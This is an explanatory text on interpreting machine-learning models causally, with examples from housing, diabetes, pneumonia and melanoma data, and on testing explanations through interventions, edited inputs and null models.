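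The causal assumptions remain in the choice of artificial models. If several causal models fit a table equally well, the network can at best average their effects, weighted by how common each model was in training. For a marker that was equally likely to be a by-product or a toxin, the ideal estimate would be 0.24, which is wrong in both cases.

### What Zhao and Hastie require

Zhao and Hastie conclude that a causal interpretation needs at least a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the subject to draw a causal graph and check the back-door criterion, and a suitable way to visualise the model. They try this on several public datasets and acknowledge that their causal assumptions are only their own judgement.

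Zhao and Hastie use data on house prices in 506 areas around Boston to estimate the effect of air pollution. They assume that pollution affects none of the other recorded features, such as crime and the age of the houses, and that those features block every back-door path. Plots from three kinds of model suggest that prices hardly change with pollution until it reaches a fairly high level, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution causes the drop, since a missing confounder could also produce it. For example, the most polluted areas might also be the noisiest.

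How to read the plot for distance from the city's employment centres depends on the causal graph. Houses further out cost more on average, but the individual curves for a random forest, which hold the other features fixed, show prices falling with distance, mostly very close to the centres. Distance probably affects some of those other features, such as crime, so the curves show only its direct effect. Zhao and Hastie take the upward trend in average prices as the total effect, assuming that none of the other features determines where an area is. A planner who mistook the direct effect for the total effect would wrongly expect prices to fall with distance overall.

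Good predictive performance is also a stricter requirement than it sounds. Zhao and Hastie use three types of machine-learning model to estimate the effect of acceleration on fuel economy in data on 398 car models. The effect appears small in all three, but its trend differs between them, and even with a correct causal graph we could not tell which trend is right.

Zhao and Hastie therefore treat these plots as a source of causal hypotheses that a more carefully designed study should test, not as a substitute for a randomised experiment.

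### Nail fungus and diabetes

A surrogate tree can also suggest causal hypotheses, though it does not provide an adjustment formula. Bastani and colleagues told three physicians that their random forest for diabetes risk would help to choose patients for preventive programmes, and the physicians found the approach reasonable. The researchers then showed them the tree they had extracted from the forest.

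The physicians were surprised by the part of the tree that covered patients over 50 with high cholesterol who had not had a clear pre-operative examination. The tree classified these patients as high-risk by default, but as low-risk if they had nail fungus, abdominal pain or red blood cells in their urine, or took arthritis medication. None of these is known to protect against diabetes, and nail fungus is more common in people with diabetes. The physicians would have expected additional diagnoses to indicate worse health and higher risk.

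They suggested that patients with more diagnoses probably visited their doctors more often. A doctor who regularly saw a patient over 50 with high cholesterol would probably have recommended ways to prevent diabetes. Patients who didn't see a doctor may not have known they were at risk.

In a causal graph of this explanation, frequent visits lead both to more recorded diagnoses and to preventive care, which reduces diabetes. The forest had no column for preventive care, so nail fungus could predict a lower risk without affecting it, just as the marker predicts deterioration when the infection column is missing.

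The forest could have harmed patients if a hospital had used it as planned. Bastani and colleagues point out that the forest might have recommended ending preventive care for patients over 50 with high cholesterol who took arthritis medication, because it rated them as low-risk. But they may have been low-risk only because they had received that care.

### How the researchers checked the explanation

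Bastani and colleagues first made sure that the pattern was in the patient records and not just an artefact of the tree. They also extracted a tree from a second forest, trained on 402 patients of another healthcare provider. This tree had a similar branch for non-smokers over 48 with high blood pressure. It classified them as high-risk by default, but as low-risk if they had chest or muscle pain or took an antidepressant.

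The second provider's data matter because the pattern is weak for any single diagnosis. Within the subgroup at the first provider, the correlation between abdominal pain and diabetes was about −0.10. In a group of 250 patients, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in eight.

The researchers tested the physicians' explanation on the records of 9,370 patients from 375 other providers. Among those over 50 with high cholesterol, they compared the share diagnosed with diabetes by the number of visits in the past year. The share was higher for patients with no visits than for patients with one. Beyond one visit, it rose with the number of visits, presumably because sicker people see their doctors more often.

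This result supports the physicians' explanation, since they had predicted that patients who stayed away would be at higher risk. It does not prove that explanation, because the researchers counted visits and had no record of preventive advice. Patients with no visits could have a high rate of new diagnoses even if preventive care did nothing. People who rarely see a doctor may go only when they feel ill, and someone who has stayed away for a year has had longer to develop diabetes without anyone noticing.

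The result also fits only part of the physicians' explanation, which was about frequent visitors, because the lowest rate was among patients with a single visit. Frequent visitors might still benefit from preventive care if they were less healthy to begin with. A more direct test would compare patients with and without nail fungus who made the same number of visits and received the same advice. If the physicians are right, nail fungus should no longer predict a lower risk.

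### What the tree contributed

The tree revealed a suspicious pattern in a particular group of patients. A list of the forest's most important features would not have shown it, because none of the features in that part of the tree were among the 40 with the highest influence scores, which measure how much each feature contributes to the forest as a whole. Abdominal pain had a correlation of only 0.008 with diabetes across all patients, so the overall figure did not reveal the negative correlation in the subgroup.

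All of the causal information came from outside the model. The physicians knew that nail fungus does not prevent diabetes, and they thought of a common cause that was not in the table. The researchers then found new data that could have refuted this explanation. If the physicians had known less about diabetes, they might have accepted the branch as a medical discovery.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) gives a similar role to explanations based on associations. They can suggest hypotheses, but stronger claims need evidence about the causal structure and results that hold across different environments. The data from other providers offer some evidence that the pattern holds elsewhere, though the providers may all share the same habits of care.

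The physicians noticed two other patterns that nobody tested in the same way. One was that, among patients under 48 with high cholesterol, the tree for the second provider gave the younger ones a higher risk. The physicians thought of two explanations, which fit the tree equally well: high cholesterol at a young age might be a sign of more serious disease, or doctors might put more effort into prevention with older patients.

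The other pattern concerned impaired fasting glucose, a form of pre-diabetes. It was very predictive at the second provider but not at the first. The second provider had recorded the diagnosis for 10% of its patients, and the first for only 1%. This may reflect how carefully each provider tested for the condition or recorded it, rather than a difference in how the disease works.

### Where to run a stop-smoking programme

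The stop-smoking question in Bastani and colleagues' user study is easy to interpret causally. The researchers told participants that smoking increases the risk of diabetes, then gave them three groups the hospital could target: patients over 50 with high cholesterol, patients over 50 with chronic lower back pain, and patients with several conditions.

This works well as a test of reading, but it could fail as advice to a hospital even if the tree matched the forest perfectly and smoking had exactly the effect that the forest had learned. The tree predicts only "high risk" or "low risk", so a split on smoking is useful only where it changes that label.

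Suppose a model labels patients as high-risk if their probability of diabetes is above 0.5. Quitting smoking would reduce that probability from 0.55 to 0.45 in one group of 1,000 smokers, and from 0.90 to 0.70 in a second group of the same size. A tree fitted to the labels would split on smoking only in the first group, because everyone in the second is high-risk whether or not they smoke. Yet a programme that got everyone to quit would prevent 100 cases in the first group and 200 in the second.

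Another question in the study was for which patients a diagnosis of chronic lower back pain might "newly introduce" a high risk of diabetes. The diagnosis can change a patient's label in the tree, but as a medical claim, the wording suggests that back pain causes diabetes, which nothing in the study supports.

To choose whom to treat, a hospital needs to know how much treatment would change each group's outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates three quantities that the word "risk" can blur:

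- The predicted risk, E[Y | X], which averages over whatever treatment people with features X received in the past.
- The risk without treatment, E[Y(0) | X].
- The effect of treatment, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X].

Y(1) and Y(0) are a person's outcomes with and without the treatment. The diabetes forest predicts risk. The hospital could use the risk without treatment to find the patients in most danger, but it needs to know the effect of the programme to prevent the most cases of diabetes.

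*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyses an experiment on more than 53,000 college students in New York, in which randomly chosen students received reminders to renew their applications for financial aid. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%.

Athey and colleagues found that a college's reminders worked better for students who were already fairly likely to apply and needed only a small push. They estimated that if the college could remind only some students, choosing those least likely to apply would do very poorly. With their preferred rule, reminding half of the students would achieve about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

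Reminders are different from a stop-smoking programme, and high-risk patients may well benefit most from quitting. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) finds that targeting by risk usually does better than choosing people at random. Targeting by the effect of treatment could do better still, but effects are harder to estimate than risks. A hospital with no experimental data could reasonably begin with its high-risk patients, but it would have less reason to begin with patients whose path through the tree happens to include a split on smoking.

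### Asthma and pneumonia

A better-known medical example also involves a model that learned from the results of past treatment. In the 1990s, researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes one system that learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. Hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

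The most accurate model was a neural network, and the researchers assumed it had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct the network for asthma but decided not to use it on patients, because they could not tell what other dangerous patterns it might contain.

Their concern was reasonable. Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more readable model on data from 14,199 of these patients. It learned the asthma pattern again and also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care, but recommended further investigation before changing the model.

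The evidence for the asthma explanation is less direct than its fame suggests. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) reports that the doctors thought asthmatic patients had probably gone straight to hospital or intensive care. They added that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Neither account describes a check like the one on the diabetes patients' visits.

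In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman calls the level of care a confounder in this example. On the doctors' account, however, patients received that care because they had asthma, which makes it a consequence of asthma. Asthma could then have caused a lower risk of death under the hospitals' usual practice. The error arises when someone uses the model to change that practice.

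Suppose 95% of asthmatic patients receive intensive care, and the death rate is 5% for those who receive it and 25% for those who don't. The recorded death rate for asthmatic patients is then 0.95 · 0.05 + 0.05 · 0.25 = 6%. If the rate for other patients is 11%, a model will correctly predict that asthmatic patients are less likely to die. A hospital that then treated all asthmatic patients as outpatients would raise their death rate to 25%.

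Caruana therefore argues that whether the learned pattern is right depends on its use. An insurer setting aside money for patients who will survive should use the lower figure, provided care stays the same. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know the risk without hospital treatment.

The readable model adds up a separate score for each feature, so an expert can delete the score for asthma or replace it with a higher one. This makes the model safer, but deleting the score does not show how dangerous it is to send an asthmatic patient home. The replacement score has to come from medical knowledge or from data on similar patients who received different care. Caruana also warns against simply removing the asthma column from the data. The table also has a column for wheezing, for example, and a retrained model might learn part of the same pattern from it.

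### Extracting equations for science

Scientists also have reason to look for causes inside a predictive model because a neural network that predicts something very accurately may have learned relationships that nobody has yet described. In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman argues that researchers could extract structural equations from such a network and treat them as candidate explanations of the world.

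A neural network is already a set of equations, but it has far too many, and most of its variables mean nothing to a reader. To simplify it, researchers propose a small structural model with variables that people can name. They link each variable to part of the network, then intervene on the variable and that part to see whether the model and the network respond the same way.

Buijsman describes a test of this technique on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca had to answer "yes" only if a price fell between two limits. Wu and colleagues found that structural models with at most two additional variables matched its behaviour in 85% of test cases and also worked well when the limits changed.

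Those equations describe only how Alpaca handles prices. But if a network predicts temperature from carbon dioxide and sea ice, the equations extracted from it contain physical variables, and a scientist can read them as a hypothesis about the climate. Buijsman expects such hypotheses to contain errors even when the equations describe the network accurately.

Confounding is one source of error. Equations extracted from a pneumonia model would show asthma as lowering the risk of death, because the model learned that pattern. Recording the level of care as another input might help in this case, but Buijsman doubts that adding variables will solve the general problem. A predictive model relates its inputs to its output but does not represent how the inputs affect one another, so equations extracted from a model of the ward could not show whether the marker was a by-product of infection or a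 toxin.

Buijsman contrasts these models with machine learning designed for causal questions. One such method, double machine learning, estimates a feature's effect in three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the feature from its confounders, and subtract the prediction from the feature's actual value.
2. Train another model to predict the outcome from the same confounders, and subtract in the same way.
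3. Measure how the remainders vary together, using different data from the data used for training.

On the ward, infection status predicts both the marker and deterioration. The variation it doesn't predict in one is unrelated to the variation it doesn't predict in the other, so the method correctly gives the marker an effect of 0. It would also give 0 if the marker were a toxin that caused the infection, but that would be wrong because infection would then be a consequence of the marker, not a confounder. The method therefore still needs a causal graph from another source.

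Buijsman's example of a successful explanation from this method comes from a 2022 study of oil spills by Cao and colleagues. They drew a causal graph, then estimated the strength of each arrow. They found that chemical dispersants slow the microbial breakdown of oil in low-salt water and speed it up in saltier water.

Predictive models can also violate physical laws. Buijsman cites a climate network, discussed by Kawamleh in 2021, that violates conservation of energy, especially outside the range of its training data. Equations that accurately described this network would violate the same law.

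Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) give a clear example from physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a neural network on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small amount of data to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions were poor, and when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they found a nonsensical law of gravity. They got different laws from different parts of the data.

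The formula came from the network after its extra training, so it does not directly show how the network had predicted the orbits. But it does show that learning to predict orbits accurately had not prepared the network to recover the law behind them. The researchers could recognise the mistake because they had used Newton's laws to create the data. Scientists who extract equations in a field without an established theory have no such laws to compare them with, so Buijsman expects them to refine the equations through interventions.

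## Testing a causal explanation by intervention

An analyst with access to a neural network can check a claim about it by changing an input and running it again. It is much harder to check whether an equation extracted from the network holds for the climate, because nobody can rerun the climate with less sea ice.

### Agreement on edited inputs

To test a surrogate tree by intervention, the analyst edits one value in a case x to get x′ and calculates the change the tree predicts, T(x′) − T(x). The analyst then runs the learned model on both versions and compares the predicted change with the actual change, f(x′) − f(x). *Agreement on edited inputs* is the share of edits for which the two changes match. If the outputs are numbers, the analyst has to decide beforehand how close the changes must be to count as a match.

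Fidelity compares only T(x) with f(x), so it can be high even when agreement on edits is low. The ward tree that splits only on infection has a fidelity of 90%, but it predicts that editing the marker will have no effect. The edit changes the model's prediction for every patient, a true input effect of 1, so the tree's agreement on marker edits is 0%.

The test should compare changes in output, not just the outputs for the edited cases. After every marker is reversed, the infection tree gives the same output as the model for the 100 patients whose marker and infection status did not match before. But the tree was wrong about the model's output for those patients' original records, so it is still wrong about the effect of the edit.

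Averaging agreement over many features can also mislead. Suppose a model has 20 inputs and uses only one. A tree with no questions, which gives everybody the same prediction, would be right about the effect of at least 95% of single edits, because changing any of the other 19 inputs has no effect on the model's prediction. Analysts should therefore report agreement for each feature separately.

If editing one input changes the prediction even once, the model uses that input. Showing that the model never uses it takes many more tests, which are conclusive only if they cover every combination of input values. If the edit changes no predictions in 300 randomly chosen cases, the analyst can be 95% confident that it would change the prediction in fewer than 1% of similar cases, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

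Changing one input at a time can miss causes when each is sufficient on its own. Suppose a model predicts 1 if a patient has an infection or a positive marker, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, changing either input alone leaves the prediction at 1, so an analyst might conclude that neither matters. Changing both inputs changes the prediction to 0.

A causal graph needs a different test when it shows a feature affecting the prediction through other features. The ward's graph correctly shows that infection affects the prediction through the blood test results, although editing the infection column does not change the prediction. Testing this effect would require clearing patients' infections, repeating their blood tests and running the model on the new results. Editing the input is enough when the graph shows no effect, direct or indirect. In the earlier simulation with shapes, for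 example, an analyst could have erased triangles from the images and seen that the predictions stayed the same.

### Violet ink and a thermometer

Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a neural network that recognises melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The network had approval as a medical device in Europe. Doctors often mark suspicious moles with violet ink, and the researchers wanted to know whether the ink affected the diagnosis. They photographed 130 moles and melanomas with and without ink on the skin, then cropped the photographs to remove the ink. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

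| | No ink | Ink | Ink cropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign moles wrongly flagged, out of 107 | 17 | 58 | 3 |
| Melanomas correctly flagged, out of 23 | 22 | 23 | 23 |

The researchers applied the ink themselves and photographed the same moles with and without it, so differences between marked and unmarked patients cannot explain the result, although the study's title calls it an "association". Two photographs of one mole may differ slightly in lighting or angle, but that is unlikely to account for 41 extra false alarms. The network still ranked melanomas above benign moles fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.922 with ink and 0.969 without. The ink seems mainly to have raised many benign moles' scores above the threshold.

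Cropping was a less precise intervention because it removed the surrounding skin along with the ink and changed how much of the picture the mole filled. Removing only the ink should have returned the number of false alarms to about 17, but cropping reduced it to 3. Either of the other changes could have contributed to the further drop.

The experiment also does not show why the network responds to ink. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common in the melanoma images used for training. Testing that explanation would require retraining the network on different images.

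A much smaller test attracted wide attention in April 2020. Kayser-Bril's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* describes how AlgorithmWatch submitted photographs of people holding thermometers to Google Vision Cloud, a service that labels images. The service labelled one photograph of a dark-skinned person "gun" and a similar one of a light-skinned person "electronic device". Any other difference between the two photographs could have caused the different labels.

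AlgorithmWatch then edited a single photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, placing a salmon-coloured overlay on the hand. The overlay changed the label for that photograph from "gun" to "monocular", but an overlay can alter contrast and texture as well as colour. Overlays in green or dark brown would have helped show whether the lighter skin colour caused the change or any overlay would have done so.

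One photograph also gives little evidence about the average effect of skin colour. Google replied that it had found no evidence of systemic bias, and that the service had mislabelled objects as firearms across a range of skin tones. Agathe Balayn, a bias researcher who tested several more images, thought the example might be an inaccuracy without a statistical bias, and said nobody could call the system biased without more rigorous testing.

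By 6 April, the service no longer returned "gun" for the photograph. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Google now displays that label only when the system recognises a gun with high certainty. A higher threshold could remove the label even if skin colour affected the score as much as before. A test that recorded scores instead of labels could detect that effect.

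### Editing features that people can name

Macro-level image features such as wing shape are harder to change in isolation than numbers in a table. Sani and colleagues treat each feature as an unknown function of the pixels. Some of these functions, such as overall lighting, may depend on the whole image, and different functions may depend on exactly the same pixels. They note that simulated interventions may be more informative than observational data where they are possible, but the analyst first needs a way to change one feature without changing the others.

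Image generators can now make such changes, and researchers have developed checks on the results. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, use three:

- Composition: a request for no change should return the same image.
- Reversibility: making a change and then undoing it should also return the same image.
- Effectiveness: separate classifiers should detect the requested change and find the patient's other attributes unchanged.

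In one test, Xing and colleagues edited images to change only the view, which depends on whether the X-rays pass through the chest from the front or the back. The classifiers detected the new view in 99.6% of the edited images and the patient's original sex in 94.8%, but they matched the original status for fluid around the lung in only 72.6%. Some of these errors may come from the classifiers rather than the edits. Even so, if a pneumonia prediction changed after such an edit, an analyst could not be sure that the view was responsible.

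Other generators have similar problems. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) examined a method that edits images according to written instructions and found that the results depended heavily on the wording. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, describe a generator designed to preserve correlations between features. This may make the edited images look more natural, but if changing one feature also changes another, the test no longer measures an input effect, and it measures a total effect only if the first feature actually influences the second.

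*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that an edited image may reflect what the generator has learned about realistic images as much as it reflects the classifier's behaviour. The paper's method instead alters a chosen region directly, guided by the classifier and without a separate generator. This suits an auditor who wants to know whether changing one part of the lung is enough to change the prediction, even if the altered image does not look realistic.

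Some systems automate the whole experiment. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose features that an image classifier might rely on, then generate and edit images to test them. To check a conclusion, the system creates one set of images with the feature and another without it. If the classifier's scores for the two sets are too similar, the system starts another round of tests.

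It found that the image model CLIP recognised teachers by their classroom backgrounds, and that a pedestrian detector for self-driving cars relied on crosswalks. In another case, it first concluded that a classifier associated teddy bears with educational settings, but further tests suggested that the scores depended on a child interacting with the bear. Generated images of classrooms tend to contain children, so comparing two sets of generated images can be confounded, just as comparing two sets of real ones can.

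Language models make similar experiments possible with text. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) wrote structural causal models that generate facts about invented people, such as a job applicant's gender, education and experience. GPT-4o then turned the facts into a personal statement. To make a counterfactual, the researchers changed one fact, recalculated the facts it influences, and had GPT-4o rewrite the statement from the same outline and personal background, without choosing words at random.

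The resulting change in a screening model's prediction is a total effect, because changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and experience. The effect is exact for statements produced this way, but real applicants might describe the same facts quite differently.

### Explanations as answers to chosen questions

In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance results, so it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explaining neural networks has similar problems. Several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights.

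The paper proposes treating every explanation as a surrogate that answers causal queries, such as "What would the output be if this value were 0?" Researchers have to choose which queries matter and how much weight each should have (μ), which kinds of explanation to allow, and how to measure a wrong answer (D). The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average of D(the model's answer to q, e's answer to q),

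where the average is over queries q drawn according to μ.

For the infection tree, let D be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The error is 0.1 if all the queries are about what the model predicts for recorded patients, 1 if they are all about how editing the marker would change the prediction, and 0.55 for an equal mixture. Fidelity and agreement on edited inputs are therefore the same kind of measure with different queries, and a fidelity score cannot replace a test of the queries that users care about.

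If even the best explanation of the allowed kind has a large error, researchers should allow another kind, such as a larger tree. A different problem arises when several incompatible explanations all have the lowest possible error. The paper calls such a task non-identifiable and gives a small example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B. The output is 1 if either unit is 1:

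A := X, B := X, output := A or B.

The network could work through A, through B, or through both. All three explanations give the right output for every input. We cannot choose between A alone and B alone by preferring simpler explanations, because they are equally simple.

Intervening on the units shows which explanation is correct. If a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which rules out the explanation that uses only B. The same test on B rules out the explanation that uses only A, leaving the one that uses both.

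The ward example was similar. Two trees fit perfectly, one using infection and the other using the marker, and one edited patient was enough to choose between them. Adding queries can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly, but in a large network researchers may not know in advance which interventions would separate the explanations. In that case, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one.

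### Comparing the result with a null model

A null model lacks the mechanism that a researcher claims to have found. The researcher can make several by giving copies of the network random weights, then apply the same explanation method to each. If k of B null models score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 null models, none of which scores as well, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

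*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers or formulas that predict a property of a text from a network's internal activity. Probes of BERT, a language model, distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance at every layer. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes of the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes apparently used information that was already in the words and did not depend on what BERT had learned.

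Other results passed the test, at least in part. Probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, significantly better from BERT than from the random copies, but only in the middle layers. Another experiment used the activity of a model called Pythia-160m to predict where places are. The numbers that represent words at the model's input already explained about 45% of the variation in location. Predictions from the final layers were better than those from random layers given the same input, so the model had learned to add some spatial information.

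Random weights are a less natural comparison for surrogate trees, because a network with random weights still responds to its inputs and a tree can describe those responses correctly. A high score on random networks would show that the score is little evidence of what training added, but the tree's input effects could still be correct.

A tree fitted to real outcomes can be a more useful comparison. On the ward, a tree fitted to deterioration also splits on infection, so it and the infection tree match the model's predictions equally often. The infection tree's fidelity is therefore not evidence that it captures how the model works.

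The paper describes comparison with random networks as a weak test. A tree may fit a trained model much better than it fits a random network and still wrongly predict the effect of an edit.

### Models with known causes

Researchers can also test an explanation method on a model built to use particular inputs. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They then measured how much of the total importance score each method assigned to that word. A perfect result is 1. They tested two versions of the model, one of which responded to the trigger more reliably:

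| Method | More reliable model | Less reliable model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing parts of the prompt in turn | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.04 | −0.01 |

Removing words did best on both models, unsurprisingly, because the more reliable model was trained to respond differently when one particular word was missing. Integrated gradients estimates importance by moving gradually from a blank input to the real one, which Lee and colleagues suggest suits text poorly because there is nothing halfway between two words. The low scores for the less reliable model are harder to interpret, since the trigger word did not always determine its response.

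Methods that work on simple models may fail on slightly more complicated ones. On hand-built models that added up weighted inputs, every method had an error close to 0. When some inputs could cancel the effects of others, the errors ranged from 0.055 to 0.470.

Lee and colleagues also trained image classifiers to recognise shapes on backgrounds that gave no information about the shape. The explanation methods assigned at least 94% of the importance to the shape in one type of network, but only about 70% in another. The second type may have used the background, or the methods may have been wrong. Training data alone cannot settle this, so the researchers also built some networks by hand.

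The texts by Toker and colleagues provide a test on more realistic material. The researchers compared each method's estimated effect with the actual change in prediction, using an error measure where 0 is perfect. They also measured how often a method correctly judged which of two changes had the larger effect on each possible prediction.

The best method used an existing text that was similar to the original but had the changed feature. Its average error was 0.34, and it ordered the effects correctly 74% of the time. When language models edited the original text instead, the error was 0.55 and the order was correct 49% of the time, about as often as guessing would be.

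On an earlier benchmark, edits by language models had instead beaten the search for similar texts. The correct answers for that benchmark were restaurant reviews that people had edited. Toker and colleagues think language models did well there because they imitate human editing, which may not reflect how a text would differ if the underlying facts had been different. A method's score can therefore depend on how researchers define the true effect, even when they know exactly how they produced the texts.

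### What to report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state what their claim covers, how uncertain it is and which other explanations remain possible. For a version of the ward model with hundreds of inputs, a short report might contain:

- The claim: changing the recorded marker from positive to negative changes the prediction from 1 to 0. This concerns the program, not the patient's risk of deterioration.
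- The intervention: the analyst changed only the marker entry, left every other entry alone and ran the program again.
- The range of inputs: the analyst drew 300 patients at random from this ward's records of people with a positive marker. The test did not cover other wards or records with missing entries.
- The uncertainty: the prediction changed for all 300 patients. With 95% confidence, the edit would fail to change it for fewer than 1% of similar patients. The test does not rule out that the program also uses other inputs.

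For an edited image, the report should also state which other features changed and how the analyst checked this. If the evidence comes from a surrogate tree, the report should include how well the tree agrees with the model on edited inputs, as well as the tree's fidelity.

The report should also identify the model's version, because the analyst has to run the tests again if the model changes. Müller and colleagues, whose surrogate has to match every recorded observation, assume that the model stays the same. But Google Vision's answer for the thermometer photograph changed within three days.
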